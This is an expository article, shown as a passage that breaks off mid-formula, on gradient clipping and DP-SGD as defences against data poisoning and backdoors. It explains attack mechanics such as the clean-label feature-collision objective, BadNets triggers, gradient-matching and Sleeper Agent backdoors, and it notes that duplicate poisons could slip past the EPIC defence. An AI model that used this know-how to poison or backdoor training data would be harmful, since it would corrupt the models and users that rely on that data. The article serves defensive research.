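# Gradient shaping as a defence against data poisoning: how well it works

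## How poisoned data acts through gradients, and how the defence limits it

Gradient shaping is a defence against data poisoning, the practice of planting harmful examples in a machine-learning model's training data. Most modern models learn through many small corrections. Each training example produces its own correction, called a gradient, and the training program averages these gradients before it changes the model. Gradient shaping limits the size of each example's gradient, and often adds random noise, so that no single example can change the model much. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* and tested the idea with DP-SGD, an algorithm that other researchers had built to protect the privacy of people whose records appear in training data.

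### Poisoning attacks

Suppose a company retrains its spam filter every week on the mail it has received. An attacker sends junk messages stuffed with words from ordinary business mail, such as "meeting" and "invoice". Users correctly mark the messages as spam, so the next version of the filter treats those words as signs of spam and starts to block real mail. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes this attack on SpamBayes, a filter that scores messages by the words in them. The US standards institute NIST (2025) records similar attempts outside the laboratory, in campaigns around 2016 that sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Such attackers don't need access to the company's computers. They only need a way to get examples into its data, and many developers gather data from anonymous sources on the web.

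The attack on the spam filter is indiscriminate, meaning it lowers the model's overall accuracy. The simplest indiscriminate attack flips labels in the training set, for example by labelling pictures of coats as dresses. According to NIST, label flipping may require poisoning a large percentage of the examples, and the damage usually shows up in standard accuracy figures.

Targeted attacks are harder to notice. The attacker picks one input, or a few, and tries to make the model misclassify just those while accuracy elsewhere stays the same. An attacker who controls the labels can do this with several mislabelled examples. Often someone else does the labelling, though, and a wrong label may give the poison away. Researchers have therefore concentrated on clean-label poisons, whose labels look correct to a human. Goldblum and colleagues set out a method that Shafahi and co-workers published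 in 2018. The attacker takes a target image t, say a dog, and an ordinary image x₀ from the class that the dog should end up in, say a fish. The poison is the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − x₀‖²

where f(x) is the list of internal features that a trained network computes from x. The term with f pulls the poison towards the dog as the network represents it. The term with β keeps the poison looking like the original fish. A person who checks the data sees a fish with the label "fish". A network that trains on it tends to assign that region of its feature space to fish, and the dog lies in the same region.

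In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the model to misbehave whenever an input contains a chosen trigger. BadNets, which NIST describes as the first backdoor attack, was published in 2017. It added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Clean-label backdoors, which leave the labels unchanged, typically require more poisoned examples.

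### From one example to a model update

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. For each training example a loss function measures how wrong the model's answer is. The per-example gradient g is the vector of slopes of that loss, one for each parameter, and a small move of the parameters against g reduces the loss on that example. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, each step uses a batch of b examples. The program computes their gradients, averages them, and moves the parameters against the average:

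θ ← θ − η · (1/b) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b)

The learning rate η scales the parameter update. In the setting that Hong and colleagues study, the attacker can add examples but cannot directly change the parameters or the training code, so the poisoned examples affect the model only through their gradients. Dividing by b scales every example's gradient equally but does not limit the size of any of them, because a gradient can have any length.

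Logistic regression, a simple classifier, shows how a poisoned example can produce a long gradient. The model outputs a probability p that the input x belongs to class 1, and the per-example gradient is (p − y)·x, where y is the label, 0 or 1. Suppose the model has learned the class well and gives p = 0.99. With the correct label, y = 1, the gradient is −0.01x. If an attacker has flipped the label to 0, the gradient is 0.99x, which points the opposite way and is long enough to cancel the gradients of 99 correctly labelled copies of the example.

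Poisons can work through the direction of their gradients rather than the length, and a limit on length does not change direction. Witches' Brew, a 2020 attack that Goldblum and colleagues also describe, adjusts clean-label images until their gradients line up with the gradient that would push the target into the wrong class. Ordinary training steps on those images then carry out the attack.

### DP-SGD step by step

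*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) gave DP-SGD its standard form. DP-SGD adds two settings to ordinary SGD, the clipping norm C and the noise multiplier σ. Each training step runs as follows.

1. Compute the gradient g of every example in the batch separately.
2. Multiply each g by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is its length. A gradient no longer than C stays as it is, and a longer one shrinks to length C without changing direction.
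3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide the total by b and move the parameters against the result, as in ordinary SGD.

Clipping in DP-SGD limits how much each example contributes to an update, but not how many examples the attacker controls. Suppose a model has two parameters, the clipping threshold C is 1, and a batch has three examples. Two are clean, with gradients (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each of length 1. The third is poisoned, and its gradient of (−10, 0) points against the clean examples' average. Without clipping, the batch average is (−2.8, 0), so the poison decides the direction of the update. Clipping shrinks the poisoned gradient to (−1, 0), and the batch average becomes (0.2, 0), which points the same way as the clean average. The poison still weakens the update, since the batch average would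 be about (0.53, 0) if the third gradient were zero. If a second copy of the poisoned example joins the batch, the clipped gradients sum to (−0.4, 0) and the poison again reverses the update.

With σ = 1, the noise in each coordinate of the average has a standard deviation of one third, which is more than the 0.2 that the three examples produced together. Larger batches help. In a batch a hundred times as large, with the same proportions, the average would still be 0.2, but the noise would fall to about 0.003. However, noise is added to every parameter, so its total length grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters and σ = 1, that length is about 1,000 times C, while the clipped gradients of 256 examples can add up to at most 256 times C. Training can still succeed because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and partly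 cancels out, but the model loses accuracy. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) proves a lower limit on the noise that strong worst-case privacy requires, and in its experiments noise at that level already reduced accuracy substantially.

Clipping also shortens the long gradients of clean examples, which can bias the average. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) notes that earlier analyses predicted poor training at small values of C, yet DP-SGD often remains effective there. Clipping can also protect less as training proceeds, because C is an absolute limit while clean gradients tend to shrink. Late in training, when a typical clean gradient might have length 0.01, a poisoned example whose gradient still reaches C = 1 counts as much in the average as a hundred clean examples.

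Papers write the algorithm in different ways, and their noise settings are not always comparable. This text follows Abadi and colleagues and Ertan and van Dijk, who add the noise to the sum before dividing by b. *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020) divides first and adds noise afterwards, so the noise has to be b times smaller for the same effect. *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (2022) leaves out the division. Hong and colleagues print the noise with standard deviation σ, without C or b. For C = 4, σ = 0.1 and b = 100, the convention here gives noise of 0.004 per coordinate of the average, whereas a literal reading of their printed line gives 0.1, or 25 times as much. Their experiments used an existing library, TensorFlow Privacy, so the printed line may not match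 what the code did.

### Clipping the whole batch is a different operation

Ordinary training often includes a different operation that is also called gradient clipping. It averages the gradients in a batch first, then scales the average down if it is longer than some limit. Abadi and colleagues remark that clipping after averaging usually suffices outside privacy work. *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2021) identifies the order of the two operations as the key difference from DP-SGD. Whole-batch clipping multiplies all the gradients in a batch by the same factor, so it cannot change their relative sizes.

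The three-example batch shows how this affects a poisoned example. The last column gives the length of the poisoned gradient as a share of the sum of all three gradient lengths.

| Treatment (limit 1, no noise) | Batch average | Poison's share of total length |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | (−2.8, 0) | 83% |
| Whole-batch clipping | (−1, 0) | 83% |
| Per-example clipping | (0.2, 0) | 33% |

Clipping the gradient of the whole batch shortens the step, which keeps one extreme batch from wrecking the model. But the poisoned examples still set the step's direction, because clipping reduces their influence and that of the clean examples by the same proportion.

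Whole-batch clipping is routine in language model training. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) lists a limit of 1.0. *Apertus* (2025) describes two open language models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained with a limit of 0.1. This was so low that clipping took effect at almost every step, and the developers noticed no influence on the results. In the 32 training runs of *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), between 98.7% and 99.99% of the gradient norms logged after warm-up exceeded the limit of 1. According to that paper, this may matter little because AdamW, the optimiser in those runs, normalises the size of its updates anyway, so a nearly constant rescaling need not change them much. Listing "gradient clipping 1.0" in a training report is therefore no evidence of protection against poisoning.

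Whole-batch clipping can support a privacy guarantee with enough noise, and *DataGuard* (2026), a paper on hardware for private training, lists it as one of two options. With clipping threshold C and batch size b, replacing one example can move the clipped batch average by up to 2C, compared with at most 2C/b under per-example clipping. For the same C, whole-batch clipping therefore needs b times as much noise.

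Per-example clipping is rarer largely because it takes more computation. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, observed that most software frameworks did not supply gradients for individual examples in a batch, and presented a faster way to compute the lengths of those gradients. Seven years later, *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* still described per-example clipping as the computational bottleneck of private training, and reported that adding the noise took almost no extra computation.

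### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a promise about a training procedure. Informally, the procedure should produce much the same range of models whether or not any one example is in the data. The procedure has to be random for this to make sense, and the promise concerns the probabilities of its possible results. Abadi and colleagues state it formally. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models,

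Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

The privacy budget ε measures how much one example can change these probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for failure, preferably below one divided by the number of examples. Leaving δ aside, one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to about 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and almost 3,000 at ε = 8.

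The inequality applies to an attacker's success as well as to a privacy breach. Let S be the set of models that misclassify the attacker's target, and suppose that clean training produces such a model once in a thousand runs. If ε is 1, one poisoned example can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a thousand (plus δ). If ε is 8, the bound is above 1, so it doesn't limit the attacker's chance of success. Group privacy gives the looser bound that applies when an attacker poisons several examples.

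In DP-SGD, ε depends on σ, the number of steps, and the fraction of the data in each batch. Abadi and colleagues give the example of a run of 10,000 steps with 1% of the data in each batch, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, which yields an ε of about 1.26. The clipping norm C does not affect ε, because the noise grows in proportion to C. Clipping without noise gives no differential privacy guarantee, however small C is.

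The protection against poisoning that a published ε implies depends on whether the attacker adds or replaces examples and on how the training code forms batches. Adding an example changes the clipped sum by at most C, but replacing a clean one can change it by 2C. Ertan and van Dijk explain that a guarantee against replacement therefore requires twice the noise. They also report that most implementations shuffle the data into batches but calculate ε as if each example entered each batch independently. Shuffling has weaker provable guarantees, so a published ε may overstate the protection.

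### Where the idea came from

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, had already proposed differential privacy as a general defence against poisoning. They proved limits on what an attacker can achieve by poisoning a given number of examples, and found that protection weakens as that number grows. The learners they attacked added noise either to the objective that training minimises or to the finished model, and did not use DP-SGD.

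In February 2020, Hong and colleagues objected that most existing defences tried to find and remove poisoned examples, which requires some assumption about how poisons look or behave. One such method, RONI, discards an example if adding it to the training set lowers the model's accuracy. This can catch indiscriminate poisons, but a targeted poison can pass the test because it hardly affects accuracy. A later variant checks for misclassified targets, but it works only if the defender knows which inputs the attacker is targeting. Clean-label poisons are difficult to filter out because they closely resemble normal data.

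"On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping" looks for a defence that doesn't need to identify the poisoned data. All the attacks act through gradients, and in the paper's measurements poisoned gradients were longer than clean ones and pointed in different directions. The paper defines gradient shaping as a property that a defence should have, namely that it bounds the length of gradients and minimises differences in their direction. It uses DP-SGD as an existing method to test the idea, with settings chosen to resist poisoning with little loss of accuracy, regardless of the resulting ε.

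DP-SGD only partly fits the definition of gradient shaping. Clipping fully meets the definition's requirement on length, but it leaves every gradient's direction unchanged, and the noise added to the sum blurs clean and poisoned directions alike. If DP-SGD fails against some attack, a method that acted on direction might still succeed, and Hong and colleagues called for better mechanisms. *Gradient Shaping*, a 2024 paper by Zhu, Tang and colleagues, uses the name for an attack (GRASP) that makes backdoors harder to detect, so literature searches for the term need some care.

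### How experiments measure success

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output. Each attempt is an input with the trigger in a backdoor attack, and usually a separate target in a targeted attack. In the single-poison tests of Hong and colleagues, the attacker could try up to 100 candidate images against each target. The attack counted as a success if any one of them caused a misclassification at any point in retraining, with little loss of general accuracy. Their success rates are therefore for the attacker's best attempt, and a single poison picked at random would succeed less often.

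Relative accuracy drop is the accuracy lost, divided by the accuracy of the clean, undefended model. If that model scores 90% and the poisoned one 81%, the drop is 0.10. Hong and colleagues use it to measure both the damage from poisoning and the accuracy lost to DP-SGD itself. A defended model that scores 80% on clean data has a drop of 0.11 even without an attack. A low attack success rate means little without the drop on clean data, since a defence can also stop a targeted attack by preventing the model from learning much.

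## Measurements of poisoned and clean gradients

Clipping works best as a defence if poisoned gradients are longer than clean ones, because it then shortens mainly the poisoned ones. Hong and colleagues found that poisoned gradients were longer, most clearly for poisons that contradict the clean data, such as mislabelled images. For backdoors, the difference fades as the model learns the trigger. Other researchers have found clean examples with long gradients, and effective poisons that do not stand out by their loss. Loss usually rises and falls with gradient length.

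### Feature collision and feature insertion

Hong and colleagues distinguish two ways a poison can act. In feature collision, the poison contradicts what clean examples show about the same features. For example, a coat labelled "dress" collides with the correctly labelled coats. In feature insertion, the poison adds a feature that the model does not yet rely on, such as a white square in a corner, and associates it with the attacker's label. Indiscriminate attacks work by collision, while targeted attacks combine insertion with collisions that affect only a few inputs.

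The measurements used FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. For each epoch (one pass through the training data), the researchers averaged the gradients of the clean and poisoned examples separately. They divided the length of the poisoned average by that of the clean average, and computed the cosine similarity between the two averages. Cosine similarity is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for gradients that point in opposite directions.

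To study collision, they laid coat images over dress images, with a blend setting, α, controlling how strongly the coat showed, and labelled the results "dress". They added 100 of these poisons to 10,800 clean dresses and coats and trained a linear model from scratch. They also retrained a small neural network that had already learned all ten classes, using the same 100 poisons. In both cases, the average poisoned gradient was longer than the average clean gradient, and their cosine similarity was negative. The ratio of poisoned to clean length was higher in retraining because the network had already learned the clean images, so their gradients were short. As α approached 1 in retraining, the ratio rose and the cosine similarity moved towards −1. In the linear model, both measures fluctuated more at α = 0.1 than at α = 1.

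For insertion, Hong and colleagues put a white square in the top-left corner of 1% of the training images, labelled these images "coat" and retrained the same network for 20 epochs. The images were 28 × 28 pixels, and the squares ranged from 1 × 1 to 14 × 14. The early epochs again showed a large difference in length. The differences then shrank, and by the end of retraining both the length ratio and the cosine similarity had moved closer to zero. A ratio below 1 means the poisoned gradients are shorter than the clean ones.

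These ratios compare averages, whereas clipping acts on individual gradients. The average of the clean gradients can be much smaller than the individual gradients, because those that point in different directions partly cancel out. Suppose two clean examples have gradients (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), and two poisons both have the gradient (−1, 0). All four gradients have a length of about 1, so a clipping norm of 1 would hardly change them. But the clean average is (0.1, 0) and the poisoned average is (−1, 0), so the ratio is 10. Hong and colleagues treat the averages as estimates of an individual gradient. Their clean examples were far more numerous and varied than their poisons, so cancellation probably explains part of the ratios they found.

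The evidence that all poisoning attacks share these differences is also thinner than the claim. For nine earlier attacks, the paper lists the differences that its authors would expect from the FashionMNIST results. It reports measured ratios for three attacks:

| Attack | Length ratio, ordinary training | Length ratio with DP-SGD or its Adam variant |
|---|---|---|
| Random label flipping | 2.53 | 2.22 |
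| Stronger indiscriminate attack (Steinhardt and co-workers) | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Single clean-label poison, one target | 7.46 | 1.14 |

The two indiscriminate attacks had almost the same length ratio in ordinary training, but clipping reduced only the damage from label flipping. So the length ratio alone does not predict whether clipping will help.

### Why fading weakens clipping

The gradient of a training example shrinks as the model learns that example. In logistic regression, the gradient's length is the prediction error times the length of the input. Suppose a poisoned input has length 10 and the clipping norm C is 1. When the error is 0.95, the gradient has length 9.5, and clipping removes almost 90% of it. Once the model has learned the trigger and the error is below 0.1, the gradient is shorter than 1 and clipping has no effect. Clipping can slow down the learning of a trigger, but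 the poison can still contribute a gradient of length up to C at every step.

The direction of the gradients also matters, because clean examples do nothing to reverse the poison's effect when their gradients are at right angles to the poisoned ones. Suppose a batch holds 99 clean examples with gradient (1, 0) and one backdoor example with gradient (0, 1). The average is (0.99, 0.01). Each step moves the second parameter only slightly, but the clean examples never move it back, so the changes add up over many steps. Lowering the clipping norm C to 0.1 shrinks both parts of the average tenfold and leaves their ratio the same.

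In backdoor attacks, the gradients of poisoned examples commonly fade during training. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked the training loss for nine attacks. In all nine, the loss on poisoned examples fell faster than the loss on clean ones, and in six it was almost zero after two epochs. The loss on poisoned examples fell faster for stronger attacks. The paper plotted loss rather than gradient length, but an example with almost no loss normally has a short gradient.

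Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, measured gradients in networks trained to tell frogs from aeroplanes. The training data were 10,000 photographs and 150 added images of a handwritten zero labelled "airplane". The trained networks classified every new handwritten zero as an aeroplane, whereas networks trained without the added zeros did little better than chance. Yet the median loss on the poisons was often several orders of magnitude below the loss on many of the photographs, and the ratio of median gradient lengths followed the losses closely. This measurement is closer to what clipping acts on than a ratio of averages, because it uses the median of individual gradient lengths. Hammoudeh and Lowd attribute the low loss on each poison to the poisons' similarity, since similar poisons jointly teach the model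 the same thing.

In the same experiment, the median loss on the poisons varied by seven orders of magnitude within the third epoch. A single measurement per epoch could therefore miss times when poisoned gradients are large.

By contrast, *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, found that poisoned examples had much longer gradients than clean ones at every poisoning rate and trigger strength it tested, especially in early epochs. The disagreement may come from the choice of statistic, since a few poisons that the model has not yet learned can keep the average high while the median is close to zero. The benchmark also found that long gradients were not enough for an attack when poisons made up only 0.1% of the data, because their combined effect was too weak to dominate the updates.

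An earlier version of *BackdoorBench* reports that the poisoned gradients became shorter as the number of poisons or the strength of the trigger increased. Hong and colleagues had concluded that the differences between poisoned and clean gradients grow with stronger poisons. Both results can be right, because gradients stay long when a stronger collision makes the poisons harder to fit alongside the clean data, but shrink sooner when a stronger trigger makes the poisons easier to learn.

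### Effective poisons and the EPIC defence

In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) studied how far each poisoned gradient lies from the other gradients in its class. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and with clean-label attacks that used 500 poisons each. They tried different combinations of poisons and identified the smallest subset that made an attack succeed. They call the poisons in this subset "effective poisons".

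When the victim trained a network from scratch, only 8% of the poisons made by gradient matching, the method behind Witches' Brew, were effective. In transfer learning, where the victim keeps a pre-trained network fixed and trains only a new last layer, about 90% were effective. Yang and colleagues explain the gap by the limit on how much the attacker may alter each image. Few images can produce the required gradient for a whole network within that limit, but more can do so for the last layer because it has far fewer parameters.

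Dropping high-loss or low-confidence examples removed many clean images but did not eliminate the effective poisons, which were not the examples with the highest loss. Since examples with higher loss usually have longer gradients, this suggests that clipping would not single out the effective poisons either.

Effective poisons have isolated gradients. Each starts from a different clean image, and during training its gradient moves away from those of its class and towards the gradient that would make the model misclassify the target. These gradients follow different paths, so after a few epochs each is unlike those of its class and those of the other effective poisons. The gradients of ineffective poisons stay in larger clusters.

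Yang and colleagues turned this finding into a defence called EPIC, for Effective Poison Identification. It runs as follows.

1. Train normally for a warm-up period, which lasted 10 to 30 epochs in the from-scratch experiments.
2. In each class, choose a set of representative examples, called medoids, whose gradients lie as close as possible to those of the other examples.
3. Assign every example to the medoid with the nearest gradient.
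4. Remove each medoid to which no other example belongs.
5. Train for a few more epochs, then repeat from step 2.

In symbols, the set of medoids S minimises

Σᵢ min_{j∈S} ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i and S may hold at most k examples, typically 10% to 30% of the data. An exact solution would take too long to compute, so EPIC picks medoids one at a time, each time taking the example that improves the fit most. It also replaces the full gradient with the gradient at the input to the last layer, which is much cheaper to calculate.

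EPIC comes with a theorem about training loss. Let L(θ) be the loss on the full training set, θ₀ the initial parameters and θₜ the parameters after t steps with learning rate η. Then

L(θₜ) ≤ (1 − ημ)ᵗ · L(θ₀) + (2ρG − ρ²) / (2μ)

Here ρ is the largest change in gradient length from dropping examples, and G is the maximum gradient length. The constant μ comes from an assumption that the gradient is never short where the loss is high. If dropping examples leaves the gradient unchanged, ρ is zero and the bound is the usual one for gradient descent. The theorem implies that the model should still learn well, but it does not bound the attack success rate, so the evidence for EPIC's protection comes from experiments.

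Yang and colleagues tested four attacks on CIFAR-10. Two of them, Feature Collision and Bullseye Polytope, act on the network's internal features. Feature Collision here means the dog-and-fish attack described earlier, not the broader mechanism that Hong and colleagues call by the same name. Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target with poisons in feature space. The other two attacks are gradient matching and Sleeper Agent, a backdoor that also aligns gradients. *Sleeper Agent* (2021), which introduced that backdoor, found much better alignment throughout training when the attack succeeded.

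| Attack | What the victim trains | Attack success rate, without → with EPIC | Test accuracy, without → with EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 45% → 1% | 94.95% → 90.26% |
| Sleeper Agent | Whole network, from scratch | 78.54% → 11.55% | 94.42% → 88.28% |
| Bullseye Polytope | New last layer only | 86% → 1% | 94.69% → 94.80% |
| Feature Collision | New last layer only | 40% → 0% | 94.68% → 94.81% |
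| Bullseye Polytope | Pre-trained network, fine-tuned | 80% → 0% | 92.24% → 92.38% |

The paper also compared two defences against gradient matching: EPIC, which removes isolated examples, and DP-SGD, which clips gradients and adds noise. Over 200 epochs, DP-SGD held the attack success rate to 2%, but accuracy fell to 80.71%. With k at 10% of the data, EPIC held the success rate to 2.3% and kept accuracy at 92.50%.

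An independent retest gave more mixed results. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested EPIC against gradient matching on CIFAR-10 at three limits on how much the attacker could alter each image. The attack success rate fell from 75–100% to 5–10%. However, EPIC discarded about 40% of the training images but removed fewer than 60 of the 500 poisons, while discarding 40% at random would have removed about 200. The poisons' share of the remaining data therefore rose from 1% to almost 1.5%, so the attack did not weaken because poisons became rarer overall. More likely, EPIC removed the few poisons that mattered (8% of 500 is 40). Han and colleagues did not check which poisons were effective, though, and losing so much clean data may have changed the training in other ways.

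Isolation was a much better guide to which examples were poisoned in transfer learning, where EPIC caught between 374 and 481 of the 500 poisons and discarded less than 19% of the data. EPIC failed on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. Bullseye Polytope's success rate stayed at 30%, although EPIC discarded 40% of the images and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 55.7%. Yang and colleagues had reported that the attack's success rate fell from 40% to 0% on the same dataset, in ten trials.

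Neither paper tested EPIC against an attacker who designs poisons to avoid it. Yang and colleagues argue that poisons with similar gradients throughout training would take too much computation to craft. But step 4 removes only medoids with no other examples in their cluster, so two identical copies of a poison could both stay in the training set unless the defender also removes duplicates.

### Clean examples with long gradients

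A long gradient mainly shows that the model has not yet learned an example, and many clean examples are slow to learn. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They cut the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. When they trained a model without clipping or noise, the average gradient early in training had a length of 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for well-represented digits. After ten epochs, all the averages were below 1. Averaging may explain part of the early gap, since a batch contained only two or three 8s and their gradients had less chance to cancel out.

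The gap was much larger when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained with clipping and noise. The average gradient of the 8s, the rare digit, reached a length of 170 and was still 110 after 60 epochs, while that of the common digits fell from 23 to 11. Clipping and noise kept the model from learning the 8s properly, so their gradients stayed long and clipping continued to shorten them. A defender who looked only at gradient length could easily mistake these images for poisons. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion theoretically, and *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) adds that clipping such groups also changes the direction of the whole update.

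Examples can be hard without belonging to a rare class. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) ranked clean CIFAR-10 images by two scores, the expected gradient length before training and the size of the prediction error after ten epochs. The images with the highest scores were blurry, or showed the object from a strange angle or against an unexpected background. *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023) replicated most of the original results but not those for gradient length before training, so the finding about prediction error is better supported.

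Some detection methods therefore use gradient properties other than length, such as direction and spectrum, which clipping cannot use. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) computes gradients with respect to a network's internal activations and finds that their directions separate poisoned from clean images, usually more clearly in later layers. *GradSentry* (2026) filters language-model training data by the spectrum of each example's gradient.

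### When the assumption holds

Poisoned gradients are most likely to be longer than clean ones when the poisons contradict what the model learns from clean data, especially when someone retrains a finished model on freshly poisoned data. The clean gradients are then already short, so a clipping norm slightly above their usual length would shorten the poisoned gradients and leave most clean ones unchanged. The assumption that poisoned gradients are longer is much weaker in training from scratch, where the model has not yet learned any examples and rare or difficult clean ones can have long gradients for many epochs. The assumption fails for a backdoor that the model has already learned, and it helps little against clean-label poisons that work through the direction of their gradients.

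Most of these measurements come from small image classifiers. Even the 2026 retest by Han and colleagues used ResNet-18 and VGG-16, two network designs from the mid-2010s, so the results may not carry over to larger image models. A defender can check whether they do by planting known poisons in a trial run and recording the length of each example's gradient before clipping, several times per epoch.

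## What can be proved about clipping and noise

Proofs about clipping and noise hold for every possible poison, whereas measurements of gradients cover only the attacks that someone has tried. But the proofs cover only small numbers of poisoned examples, and the strongest ones require the defender to train many models. Clipping alone limits how far a poisoned example can move the model in one step. Adding noise also limits how much poisoned examples can change the finished model, but this limit weakens quickly as the attacker adds more of them.

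### How far poisons can move the model in one step

Imagine running one step of DP-SGD twice from the same parameters θ, once on a clean batch and once on the same batch with m poisons added. Both runs draw the same noise and divide by the same b. The clean gradients and the noise then cancel out of the comparison, which leaves

θ_poisoned − θ_clean = −(η/b) · (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_m)

where h₁ to h_m are the clipped gradients of the poisons. Each has length at most C, so the poisons shift the update by at most ηmC/b. If the attacker replaces m clean examples instead, each replacement can change the sum by 2C, so the bound doubles to 2ηmC/b. With η = 0.1, C = 1 and b = 256, one added poison moves the parameters by at most 0.0004.

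Multiplying this bound by the number of steps does not give a bound for the whole of training. After the first step the two runs have different parameters, so the clean examples produce different gradients too, and these can widen the gap. Suppose the gradient of any example changes by at most L times the distance between two parameter settings. (Clipping never increases the difference between two gradients, so the same L applies after clipping.) Each step can then stretch the existing gap by a factor of 1 + ηL before the poisons add their own push. After T steps the bound is

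(ηmC/b) · ((1 + ηL)^T − 1) / (ηL)

With ηL = 0.1 and T = 100, the last factor is about 138,000, whereas simple addition would give 100. Clipping also imposes a cruder limit, because neither run can move more than about ηC per step, excluding noise. But that limit is the same whether the attacker controls one example or all of them, so it does not help defend against a small poison budget.

The one-step bound also leaves out the direction of the gradients, which affects whether the poisons outweigh the clean examples. Suppose a batch of 100 contains three identical poisons, each with its gradient clipped to length C. Together they contribute 3C. If the average of the 97 clean gradients has length 0.02C, the clean examples contribute only 97 × 0.02C = 1.94C. When the two sums point in opposite directions, the update moves in the poisons' direction, although 97% of the batch is clean. A clean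 average this small is normal late in training, because the clean gradients cancel out where the clean loss is lowest. An attacker can therefore respond to clipping by adding poisons whose gradients point in the same direction. Hong and colleagues tested attacks with several poisons as well as with one.

### Why clipping alone need not protect against wrong labels

In 2020 Menon and co-workers studied whether clipping protects a model from mislabelled data. According to *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022), they found that clipping alone does not make neural networks robust to wrong labels. Their explanation, as described in *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024), starts from a linear model, where clipping the parameter gradient has the same effect as clipping the gradient of the logit, the raw score that the model turns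 into a probability.

In logistic regression, clipping limits a mislabelled example's influence but does not remove it. The per-example gradient is (p − y)·x, so limiting its length to C is the same as limiting the size of the error p − y to C/‖x‖. Suppose that limit is 0.5 and the model gives a mislabelled example's label a probability of 0.01. Clipping reduces the size of the error from 0.99 to 0.5, where it stays even if the probability falls further. The example then cancels out 50 correctly labelled copies of itself, each with an error of 0.01, compared with 99 without clipping.

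Menon and co-workers proposed clipping the gradient with respect to p instead, where p here is the probability that the model gives to an example's label. The usual loss is −ln p, and its slope with respect to p has size 1/p, which grows without limit as p falls. Their method caps this slope at a threshold τ. The slope with respect to the logit is the slope with respect to p multiplied by p(1 − p). With τ = 10 and p = 0.001, the usual loss gives a logit slope of 0.999, while the capped loss gives 10 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.01. So a label loses its influence when the model gives it a very low probability. The drawback is that rare clean examples also lose their influence if the model has not yet learned them.

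Random labelling errors are easier to defend against than poisoning, because nobody chooses them to do damage. So if clipping gives no guarantee against random errors, it also gives none against an attacker who chooses the errors. Clipping can still help in practice, as Hong and colleagues found for random label flipping.

### How much noise it takes to hide a poison

Noise protects the model by making the attacker's push hard to distinguish from chance. A rough signal-to-noise ratio shows how much noise this takes. Suppose m poisons always have clipped gradients of length C that all point in one direction, u. Each example enters a given batch with probability γ, the sampling rate. On average the poisons then add γmC to the gradient sum at each step, and γmCT over T steps. Along u, the noise has a standard deviation of σC per step. Independent noise partly cancels out, so over T steps its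 standard deviation grows only to σC√T. The ratio of signal to noise is

γmCT / (σC√T) = γm√T / σ

The clipping norm cancels out, just as it does in the calculation of ε.

With γ = 0.01, T = 5,000 and σ = 2, the ratio is 0.35 for one poison and 3.5 for ten. If the attack succeeds when the total movement along u passes some threshold, and noise alone is enough to pass it in 1% of training runs, then one poison raises the success rate to about 2.4% and ten raise it to about 89%.

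The ratio is an estimate, because it depends on several assumptions:

- The poisons keep the same direction and full length throughout training. This favours the attacker, since real gradients usually turn and shrink as the model learns.
- The movements simply add up. In reality, clean examples may undo them or amplify them.
- Each poison enters the batches at its average rate, with no variation from chance.

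The ratio also shows a conflict between accuracy and protection. If training makes E passes through the data, then T = E/γ and the ratio becomes m√(γE)/σ. Larger batches make the noise less harmful to accuracy, but they raise γ, which increases the ratio at fixed σ and E and so helps the attacker.

### Group privacy and the attacker's cost

Differential privacy replaces these assumptions with a guarantee. The definition covers a change of one example, and applying it k times gives the group privacy bound. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in k examples, and any set S of possible models,

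Pr[D gives a model in S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[D′ gives a model in S] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

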